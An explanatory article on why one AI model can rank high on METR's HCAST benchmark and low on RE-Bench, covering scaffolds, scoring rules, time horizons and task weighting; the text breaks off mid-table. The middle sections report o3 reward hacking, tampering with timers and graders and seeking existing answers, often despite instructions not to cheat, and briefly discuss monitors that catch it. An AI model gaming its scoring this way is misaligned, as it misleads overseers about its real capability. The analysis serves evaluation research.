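# Why the same AI model can look strong on one agent benchmark and weak on another

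## Models, scaffolds, task suites and scores

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI model that can act on a computer by running commands and editing files. A model can lead on one agent benchmark and trail on another. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 got the best result up to then on a broad collection of software tasks but a weak result on a small collection of machine-learning research problems, even though the same organisation had built and run both benchmarks.

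That organisation is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit institute that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. It calls the broad collection HCAST and the small one RE-Bench. A model's scores on the two can differ for several reasons: the choice and number of tasks, the scoring method, the software around the model, and the tasks the model was trained on. Some of these have little to do with the model's ability. Telling them apart requires knowing how a benchmark score is produced, starting with a single attempt at a single task.

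### From one run to a suite score

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, testers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its outputs into actions. The scaffold gives the model the instructions, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold then runs the command in the task's environment (usually a virtual machine with some starting files) and returns the output to the model. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, which testers set in hours or in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A scorer, a program that comes with the task, then gives the result a numerical score.

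Scaffolds can be elaborate. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes one called Triframe. At each step, the model drafts a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model then rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and Triframe executes the one with the highest average. Each run could use up to 2 million tokens and 10 hours. METR first used a simpler scaffold that worked well for most leading models, but DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better with Triframe.

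For RE-Bench, the same report used a different scaffold, AIDE, because it had done better in early runs. The report also used a "best-of-k" method, in which the agent makes several short attempts and only the best one counts. For a one-hour budget, METR took the better of two half-hour attempts; the same rule gives sixteen attempts for an eight-hour budget. Scores for one model in one report can therefore come from two different agents, so differences between its results on the two suites may partly reflect the set-ups.

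METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current results page, describes the rest of the procedure. Staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set of tasks, separate from the test set. They then run the agent six independent times on each test task, for around 1,000 runs in total. Afterwards they check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide which to re-score.

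Settings vary from one evaluation to the next. In June 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models on 131 tasks, running each model eight times on each task. It allowed 8 million tokens per run for two of the models and 2 million for the other four, and it scored a run as zero if an automated monitor flagged it as cheating.

All these runs have to become one number. If *sᵢ* is a model's average result over its runs on task *i*, the simplest suite score is a weighted mean:

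*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of task *i*. The task suite is the set of tasks in the sum. Its task distribution is the kinds of task it contains and the weight each kind has in the score. The benchmark's builders choose both, and a different choice would give a different *S* for the same model.

A suite may include near-duplicate tasks, such as building a 3×3 crossword and building a 5×5 one, and an agent that manages the first will often manage the second. METR groups tasks that share a setting or method, and so are not independent, into a task family. It weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in the family, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a family of one, rather than nine times.

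### RE-Bench: seven long research problems

Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research engineering. It has seven open-ended environments, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) groups these environments by the quantity the agent has to improve.

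Two environments are about speed:

- Optimize LLM Foundry: cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script does.
- Optimize a Kernel: write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals over 10¹¹ inputs.

Three are about loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts text:

- Fix Embedding: repair a model whose internal table of word representations someone has scrambled.
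- Restricted Architecture MLM: build a text-prediction model from a limited set of operations that excludes division and exponentiation.
- Scaling Law Experiment: predict the best settings for a large training run, using only experiments less than a fiftieth of its size.

The last two are about win rates:

- Finetune GPT-2 for QA: turn a small, old model into a usable chatbot, which another model judges against two rivals.
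- Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest: get GPT-3.5 to solve as many competitive programming problems as possible in the language Rust.

None of these has a finish line. METR therefore scores them on a continuous scale, which it fixes at two points. The code the agent starts from is worth 0, and a reference solution, which an expert produced over much longer than eight hours, is worth 1. Written out, the score is

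*s* = (*y* − *y*₀) / (*y*₁ − *y*₀)

where *y* is the agent's raw result, *y*₀ that of the starting code and *y*₁ that of the reference solution. For the speed environments the raw result is the logarithm of the running time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution 100. An agent that gets it down to 200 seconds has halved the time once where the expert halved it twice, and scores 0.5. An agent that beats the reference solution scores above 1. Two of the loss environments use the logarithm of the loss minus 1.5, which has a similar effect: going from 3.5 to 2.5 earns as much as going from 2.5 to 2.0, since each step halves the distance to 1.5.

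RE-Bench also gives agents two commands that METR's other tasks lack. One computes the agent's current score and the other lists its earlier scores, so an agent can try something, measure the result and try again. This feedback suits a task where the agent has to reduce a running time, but it would defeat the purpose of the Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent has to predict a result without seeing it. METR left the Scaling Law Experiment out of the DeepSeek-V3 comparison because models often do well on it by picking lucky numbers, and best-of-k scoring gives them many chances to do so. Published RE-Bench averages can therefore cover fewer than seven tasks.

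To measure human performance, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional machine-learning experience. It recruited them from its staff's professional networks, its own job applicants and graduate students. It let them use AI assistants and asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. Their average score was 0.64. METR acknowledges that the two goals conflict, so the average may understate what the same people could have scored if they had aimed only for the best result at eight hours.

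Seven is a small number of tasks, and running time is surely one reason. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a more recent suite, has 26 long engineering tasks with budgets of 4 to 18 hours each. A single pass through it can take up to 257 hours of agent time, not counting repeat runs to average out luck.

### HCAST: many tasks of every length

Rein and colleagues at METR published HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) in March 2025. It has 189 tasks in 78 families across software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR has made 11 of the families public and keeps most of the others private to keep them out of future models' training data.

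Kwa and colleagues, who used 97 of the tasks, put their difficulty at between one minute and 30 hours of human work. In the shortest tasks, an agent has to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, it has to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a conversion script. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

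An HCAST task consists of instructions (a sentence or two up to a few paragraphs), some starting files and a scoring program. An agent can solve every task by editing text in a command-line shell. METR aimed for realistic work that someone with a few years of experience could do. It did not select tasks for being hard for current models, which sets HCAST apart from many recent benchmarks. The scoring program returns a number from 0 to 1, but for many tasks only 0 or 1 is possible. Where the scale is continuous, METR sets a target score that counts as success.

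For HCAST, METR measured how long people took to reach a fixed score, whereas for RE-Bench it measured the score they reached in a fixed time. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of METR's methods, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts on HCAST, for an hourly wage plus bonuses for success and speed. The official length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where no usable attempt exists.

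| | RE-Bench | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 environments, each its own family | 189 tasks in 78 families |
| Subject | Machine-learning research engineering | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| Human time per task | About 8 hours | About 1 minute to 30 hours |
| Instruction to the human testers | Get the best score you can in 8 hours | Reach the target score, quickly |
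| Human attempts | 71, by 61 people | 563, by 140 people |
| AI assistants for the human testers | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Score | Continuous: 0 is the starting code, 1 the reference solution | Mostly pass or fail |
| Commands for checking the score mid-run | Yes | No |

Witkin objects that METR drew its human testers largely from its own professional network, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. Other evidence also suggests that the times are long. When METR had outside contractors fix issues in one of its own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An HCAST hour is best read as an hour of work for a skilled person who is new to the project. How much this matters for comparing models depends on how METR uses the times.

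### Turning scores into a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted to place GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the leading models of 2025 on a single scale. GPT-2 can't complete any HCAST tasks, so they wrote a third suite, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), with single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, where one of the files is named "credentials.txt". The original combined suite had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and the 7 RE-Bench environments.

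METR first converts every result to a pass or a fail. For HCAST tasks with continuous scores, the pass mark is the target that the human testers had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours, which may be somewhat high because they could use AI assistants. In its DeepSeek-V3 report, METR instead used a pass mark of 0.8 for every task, well above the average expert's 0.64 on RE-Bench, and acknowledged that 0.8 was too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others.

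Converting continuous scores to pass/fail discards information and can change which model looks better. If the pass mark is 0.64 in all seven environments, an agent that scores 0.6 in each one averages 0.6 and passes none. An agent that scores 1 in two environments and 0 in the other five passes two, even though its average is only 0.29.

Some of this appears in real data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates calculated from METR's published run logs, and ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, score zero. But METR had placed DeepSeek-V3, with eight hours per task, level with a human expert at the 24th percentile on the continuous scale. Part of that difference comes from best-of-k, which raised the continuous result. The order of the top models can also change. For example, o3 did poorly on METR's RE-Bench chart but has a pass rate of 19% in the Stanford table, compared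 with 3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The second step is to fit a curve for each model:

*p*(success) = logistic(*b*(log *h* − log *t*))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The variable *t* is the time a task takes a skilled human. For each model, the fit produces *b*, which measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the function's input is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and METR often reports the 80% horizon too.

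In METR's June 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has a 50% horizon of 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two points give a *b* of about 1.09. The curve then predicts success on 93% of attempts at five-minute tasks, 30% at two-hour tasks and 9% at eight-hour tasks. The model scored 3% on RE-Bench, which is below the 9% predicted for eight-hour tasks, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

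The formula also implies that if METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the ranking doesn't change. Witkin replies that the errors are larger on some tasks than on others. Uneven errors could in principle favour one model over another, but only if that model happens to be better at the tasks with the most inflated times. Errors in the human times are therefore probably less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring how good any one model is.

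A time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others on both sides of it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page describes it as "the longest task that the model can complete", which is not quite right. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI system can work unattended, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

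For most of those tasks, some property other than length determined whether the model succeeded. If only length mattered, each task would be something like a coin toss. Another model with the same horizon might therefore succeed and fail on a different set. Models do tend to find the same tasks easy. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete, which still leaves plenty of room for models to differ in their strengths.

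The horizon also mostly measures performance on the other two suites. RE-Bench makes up 4% of the 170 tasks and, after the adjustment for families, somewhere between 8% and 10% of the weight, given the number of families in each suite. It counts for more among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, reports that the original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and RE-Bench supplied about half of those. Even so, a model can do badly on all seven RE-Bench environments and have a long horizon if it does well on enough of HCAST.

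### When two task distributions differ

This sort of mismatch is called distribution shift, which means a difference between two task distributions, such as those of training and test, or of two benchmarks. HCAST and RE-Bench differ in typical task length, subject, the feedback available during a run, and scoring. Small shifts can also happen within a single benchmark. METR thinks the tasks it added in 2026 probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the old ones.

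A shift that lowers scores can reverse a ranking only if it lowers one model's score more than another's. One possible cause is training similarity, which is how closely a test task resembles the kinds of task a model was trained on, whether or not it saw that exact task. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, describes how a developer might use this similarity on purpose. A company that wanted a longer horizon could fine-tune its model on a large number of machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, without ever seeing one of METR's tasks.

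Training tasks can resemble benchmark tasks without anyone intending it. HCAST and RE-Bench both rely on automatic scoring, which also makes tasks convenient for reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* expected faster progress on well-defined tasks for this reason, and counted both suites among them. If that is right, the resemblance may explain why a model does better on these suites than on messier real-world work more easily than it explains a gap between the two suites. It would explain that gap only if a company's training tasks looked more like one suite than the other, and companies rarely publish their training tasks.

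Similarity to training tasks is also hard to separate from other properties of a task. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites METR's speculation about why agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, than on the time-horizon suite. METR suggested that MirrorCode tasks come with a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, that companies already train on similar tasks, or both. The two explanations tend to go together because a checkable specification makes a task good training material.

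Contamination is a narrower term, meaning that the test tasks or their solutions are in a model's training data. Witkin reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks (64) have solutions available online, which he concludes are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. A public solution makes contamination possible but does not prove it, since a model may have seen a page without retaining anything useful. Still, Witkin is right that any effect would be uneven across tasks.

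Contamination and training similarity require different tests. METR checked whether DeepSeek-V3 had memorised GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions, by trying it on paraphrased versions and on 18 unpublished GPQA questions. The model did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and about 10% better on the unpublished questions. This is decent evidence against contamination, but it has no bearing on training similarity, because the unpublished questions are of the same kind as the published ones, and a model that had practised on thousands of similar science questions would do well on both.

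## Models that rank differently on RE-Bench and HCAST

On 16 April 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. Both had longer time horizons than any other public model METR had tested, yet o3's average on RE-Bench was about the lowest on METR's chart. METR and OpenAI have published enough numbers to check some of the explanations at least roughly.

### The April 2025 results

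METR spent 15 days evaluating early versions of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which summarises METR's findings, gives a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then less than two months old, had a horizon of 54 minutes. METR had updated HCAST since first testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it re-ran that model on the new version, so the update doesn't explain o3's lead.

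o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the broad suite is probably real, although the confidence intervals overlap. For the original suite, METR gives an interval of 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon. The overlap is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the lead than it seems. On METR's enlarged suite of January 2026, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. o3's horizon was thus twice as long, compared with 1.7 times as long on the original suite.

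The RE-Bench chart covered five of the seven environments. One reader who compared the charts judged that o3 had the lowest average of all the models and did about as well as o1-preview, an OpenAI model that METR had tested the previous September. o4-mini did better, which the same reader attributed to a single environment, Optimize a Kernel. With five environments, raising the score on one from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to the average, and strong models of the time scored only around 0.2 or 0.3 overall.

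In its 4 April 2025 evaluation summary, METR called Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AI research abilities impressive on a subset of RE-Bench that gives the model "ground-truth performance information". In these environments, the agent can check how well it is really doing while it works. In Anthropic's own tests, however, the model scored about 0.24 on RE-Bench, similar to its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 may therefore come partly from which environments METR included and how it ran them.

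### Explanations offered at the time

A user of the online forum LessWrong asked about this puzzle in a thread titled *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*. The user had predicted that METR's trend of lengthening horizons would not hold, and wondered whether o3's poor RE-Bench result meant the trend was about to break down.

In one reply, someone guessed that the tasks OpenAI had trained the models on were "just more similar to HCAST tasks than RE-Bench tasks", and added that there were other possibilities. This person was presumably at METR, since they refer to "previous models we tested". The explanation was still a guess because OpenAI had not published its training tasks.

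The same reply made the more easily checked observation that o3 and o4-mini had solved some HCAST tasks of more than four hours that no earlier model had done well on. This is evidence against task length alone explaining o3's poor results on RE-Bench. It doesn't fully rule that out, because RE-Bench tasks take eight hours and METR's suite had few other tasks that long.

In another reply in the thread, a commenter put the result down to the small number of tasks. The RE-Bench chart covered five tasks and the horizon chart almost 200, so the commenter would not read much into o3's low average. Sampling error is a serious possibility with so few tasks, and it could explain the result without anything particular to o3.

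A participant in a different LessWrong discussion suggested reward hacking as an explanation. On this account, o3 often tried to cheat on RE-Bench and got no credit from METR when it did, but it cheated much less on METR's other tasks. The participant also thought the result could be noise.

The training explanation is hard to test. In the same discussion, the reader who had noticed o4-mini's strong kernel result asked whether OpenAI had fine-tuned its models on that kind of task to do well on the benchmark. So people used similarity to the training tasks to explain both a low score for one OpenAI model and a high score for the other. Both explanations could be true, but without knowing the training tasks, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the idea.

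Other readers wondered about o3's good result instead. One noticed that METR had apparently given o3 and o4-mini up to 16 million tokens per run on HCAST, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. A METR employee replied that METR had originally chosen 2 million because that was enough not to limit a model, and that performance seemed to level off well before that point. The employee mostly did not expect a larger budget to help Claude much, but acknowledged that the choice might be out of date and that a colleague was looking into it.

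This reply is reasonable, though it is based on how earlier agents behaved. Reasoning models such as o3 write long chains of thought before they act, so they may use up a given budget sooner and gain more from a larger one. Even if the unequal budgets inflated o3's lead on HCAST, they would not explain why o3 did badly on RE-Bench.

### How much reward hacking could lower o3's score

Reward hacking is the only one of these explanations with published counts. OpenAI's summary reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of Optimize a Kernel, and that METR detected reward hacking attempts in about 1% of all runs. According to the summary, METR scored successful hacks as zero.

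The effect of those zeros is easy to work out. If the honest runs of a task average *m*, and METR sets a share *f* of the runs to zero, then the task's mean is

(1 − *f*) × *m*

instead of *m*. With *f* = 5/24, the kernel mean falls by 21%. In an average over five environments, the loss is a fifth of that, or about 0.04*m*. Even if o3's honest kernel runs had matched the expert's reference solution (*m* = 1), its RE-Bench average would have dropped by only 0.04. If they had scored 0.24, it would have dropped by 0.01. Five zeroed runs could reorder models that were nearly tied, but they could not take a clear leader to the bottom of the chart.

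The later counts are much higher. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) breaks o3's behaviour down by task.

| Task or suite | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| HCAST total | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

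Broadly, o3 either interfered with the program that timed or graded its work or looked for an existing answer to submit. The RE-Bench total excludes the Restricted Architecture MLM environment, where models often used forbidden operations and METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

Suppose all three hacked environments were among the five on the chart, o3's honest runs would have averaged the same score in each environment, and METR gave every hacked run a zero. The five-task average then falls by (0.25 + 0.43 + 1) / 5, or about a third, so a model that would have scored 0.24 ends up with 0.16. On HCAST, setting eight runs to zero lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point. This difference could produce the pattern METR saw if the other models' scores were reasonably close together and those models hacked less.

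A third is a high estimate, however, because METR counted attempts, including many that failed, and a failed hack keeps whatever score it earned. In many of the Rust runs, o3 wrote code to read answers that weren't available, and METR still counted this as reward hacking. METR also describes its policy differently from OpenAI, saying that it "excludes" successful hacks from its reported results. If this means that METR drops those runs, the average of the remaining runs doesn't fall, and Optimize LLM Foundry may have few or no valid runs left to average.

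Best-of-k scoring, which METR had used for RE-Bench in its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, would change the calculation again. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, each with a 25% chance of a hack. If METR removes the hacks before it picks the best attempt, there is only a 0.4% chance that no attempts remain. If METR picks the highest score first and then checks it for a hack, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the four attempts is a hack, and a successful hack will usually have the highest score. Depending on the order of these steps, o3 could lose almost none of its score on that task or most of it for the same behaviour.

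#### Whether the difference in hacking rates is real

Hacking was about 41 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, according to the counts in METR's table. (METR's figure is 43, apparently because it divided rounded percentages.) But METR searched for hacking more thoroughly on RE-Bench. It inspected the RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three environments where it had found hacking. On HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs for human review.

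METR compared a model-based monitor with a search for high scores on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five hacks, of which the monitor caught four and the search caught three. If the monitor also missed one in five hacks on HCAST, the true count there would be 10 instead of 8. Five hacks are too few to establish the monitor's miss rate, but it would have to miss almost all the hacks on HCAST to close a gap of this size.

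METR suggests three possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have made the function easier to exploit and prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, or the different scaffold may have mattered. METR had seen similar behaviour from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, though it had the impression that o3 did this substantially more often. It had not measured the overall rate for other models, so the net effect on the ranking is unknown.

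#### Whether o3 could have done the tasks honestly

A model might hack because it can't do the task, and then a zero would fairly measure its ability. METR's follow-up tests show that unclear instructions, at least, were not the cause. METR added various sentences to the prompt for Optimize LLM Foundry and ran o3 20 times with each, recording how often its first response contained a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In a separate test, METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans for the kernel task fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

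*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the write-up of a one-week course project, found that a different instruction worked better. The project ran o3 on the same task and had a language model judge each run. o3 hacked in all 10 runs with the original prompt. Neither telling it that it had to train its own model nor making the whole prompt longer and clearer changed that. The rate fell to 3 in 10 when the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. In the other seven runs, o3 tried plausible ways of speeding up the training script. It hacked again when the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague.

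If the warning had no effect, a difference as large as 10 out of 10 against 3 out of 10 would come up only about three times in 1,000. The experiment covers only one task, in a version that METR had ported to other software, and the author checked the judge on only a few examples. Still, the result suggests that o3's zeros on this task partly reflect what it attempted. That alone doesn't show whether its honest attempts were good enough to beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

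Reward hacking and training similarity may be parts of the same explanation. METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, where cheating sometimes earned a high reward, and that METR's own test environments are probably similar to the ones used in that training. If so, OpenAI may have trained o3 on tasks that closely resembled RE-Bench, which could have lowered its score by teaching it shortcuts that METR does not credit. The LessWrong reply proposed the opposite, but both explanations would produce the same chart.

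### The same models under pass/fail scoring

o3's weakness on RE-Bench does not survive a change of scoring rule: in the pass rates from Stanford AIMS Lab, it leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 19% to 3%.

A model can have a low average and a fairly high pass rate if its results are very uneven. If a passing run scores about 0.8, o3's passes alone contribute 0.15 to its average. Its other runs must then average less than about 0.11 for its overall average to be below Claude's 0.24. By the same calculation, Claude's failing runs average about 0.22. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different set-ups, but it fits a model that sometimes did well and often scored zero. Scoring hacks as zero would produce that pattern, and so would ordinary failures, such as submitting code that doesn't run.

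The fitted time-horizon curve also predicts how often a model should pass tasks as long as RE-Bench's. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which limits how steep the curve can be. Given o3's 50% horizon of 94 minutes, the curve predicts a pass rate of 16% to 22% on eight-hour tasks. Its actual rate on RE-Bench was 19%, so under pass/fail scoring o3 did about as well as its horizon predicts, and its result needs no further explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 3%, below the predicted 10% to 16% (or 9%, using its own 80% horizon).

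The scoring rule is therefore a fourth possible explanation, alongside the three that people proposed in April 2025. It doesn't directly compete with them, since hacking or a bad draw of tasks could have lowered o3's average, and the pass rate may be less sensitive to either.

### Whether later models show the same pattern

Ten models released in 2025 appear both in the Stanford table and in METR's January 2026 list of original-suite horizons. Comparing them is a better way to test whether the two suites regularly disagree.

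| Model | 50% time horizon in minutes (confidence interval) | RE-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 62% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | 44% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | 11% |
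| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 3% |

The two columns put 39 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order. The horizons include the RE-Bench tasks, but these tasks carry too little weight to explain much of the agreement.

All six disagreements are among the stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 both have a higher RE-Bench pass rate than GPT-5 but a shorter horizon. This resembles the o3 case, but the differences are small. Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 7 percentage points on RE-Bench, which has seven environments, so a model that went from always failing one environment to always passing it would gain 14 points.

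The order of the horizons is not settled either. GPT-5's horizon was only 16 minutes longer than Sonnet 4.5's on the old software (138 minutes versus 122). When METR re-ran the original tasks on Inspect, the evaluation software it now uses, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose to 164 minutes, above GPT-5's earlier 138. But GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. These numbers are not enough to conclude that the two models have different strengths.

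The gap is wider between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model specialised for coding. Codex-Max has a horizon about 60% longer than Grok 4's, but its RE-Bench pass rate is 9 points lower. Some of OpenAI's later models also do no better on RE-Bench than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 passes 35% of its runs and GPT-5.3-Codex passes 25%. These results could reflect a lasting feature of how OpenAI trains its coding models, or more hacking that METR scored as failure. The 9-point difference could also be chance, since it is still less than a single environment contributes to the pass rate.

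The eight-hour prediction gives a different result for these later models than it did for o3. They did better on RE-Bench than their overall horizons suggest, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done worse. Sonnet 4.5's horizon implies a pass rate of 20% to 26%, and it achieved 45%. Grok 4 achieved 44% against a prediction of 19% to 24%, and GPT-5 achieved 38% against a prediction of 22% to 28%.

Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may be an artefact, because METR timed people on most HCAST tasks but assigned every RE-Bench environment a length of eight hours. If some of the environments are easier than a typical eight-hour HCAST task, every capable model would look stronger on RE-Bench than on HCAST, though the order of the models would not change much.

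### What happens near the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 passes 97% of its RE-Bench runs in the Stanford table, up from 62% for Claude Opus 4.5. A better model could score at most 3 points higher, so the pass rates are no longer much help in telling which of the strongest models is better at research engineering. METR's continuous scale leaves more room for higher scores.

The time horizon has a similar problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

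The details of the analysis matter more when few tasks are left to distinguish models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Fixing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the original suite was only 12% shorter than GPT-5's. A correction that affects models unevenly could reverse the ranking of two models with similar horizons, even if neither model's performance on the tasks changed.

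Both measures are close to their limits, so these suites could miss a real difference between two current models or show one that comes from a handful of runs. The 2025 results are still more informative for studying the gap, because models then had plenty of room to do better or worse on each suite.

The comparison between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows only that a gap existed under one scoring method. The two models had different developers, training and token budgets, and they probably hacked at different rates. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, and so could the choice of the five tasks. Finding the cause would take experiments that change one thing at a time, such as rescoring the same runs with hacked runs excluded instead of scored as zero, or giving both models the same token budget.

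## How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

A benchmark's builders can change which of two models ranks higher by changing how much each kind of task counts towards the score, even if the results on each task stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a suite contains research tasks and other software tasks. Model A succeeds on 60% of the research tasks and 40% of the others, while model B succeeds on 40% and 55%. If research tasks have a share *w* of the total weight, the suite scores are

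*S*(A) = 0.60*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*) = 0.40 + 0.20*w*

*S*(B) = 0.40*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*) = 0.55 − 0.15*w*

As *w*, the weight on research tasks, increases, A's score rises and B's falls. The scores are equal at *w* = 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, and A leads only when *w* is higher.

| Share of research tasks | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.54 | B |
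| 43% | 0.49 | 0.49 | Tie |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.43 | A |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |

The same reasoning works for any number of kinds of task. Let *dₖ* be A's lead over B on tasks of kind *k*, which is negative where B is ahead. A's overall lead is the weighted average Σ *wₖdₖ*, which lies between the smallest and largest *dₖ*. Reweighting can therefore reverse a ranking only if each model leads on at least one kind of task.

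This condition is easy to meet because a "kind" can be as small as one task. In a suite of 189 tasks, two models of similar strength will almost certainly each do better on a few. Some extreme set of weights could then reverse their order, so it is more useful to ask how much the weights would have to change. In the example, a suite with 10% research tasks would need more than 40% before A took the lead.

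The condition also applies only if both models' scores cover the same mix of tasks. Suppose A now leads on both kinds of task, scoring 0.50 on research and 0.70 on software against B's 0.40 and 0.60. If 80% of A's valid runs are on research tasks but only 20% of B's are, A averages 0.54 and B averages 0.56, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This could happen on a real benchmark if testers drop hacked runs and one model hacks mostly on the easier tasks.

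Kwa and colleagues report success rates separately for HCAST and RE-Bench, so the condition can be checked on real models.

| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| o4-mini | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| o1 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 0.46 | 0.11 |

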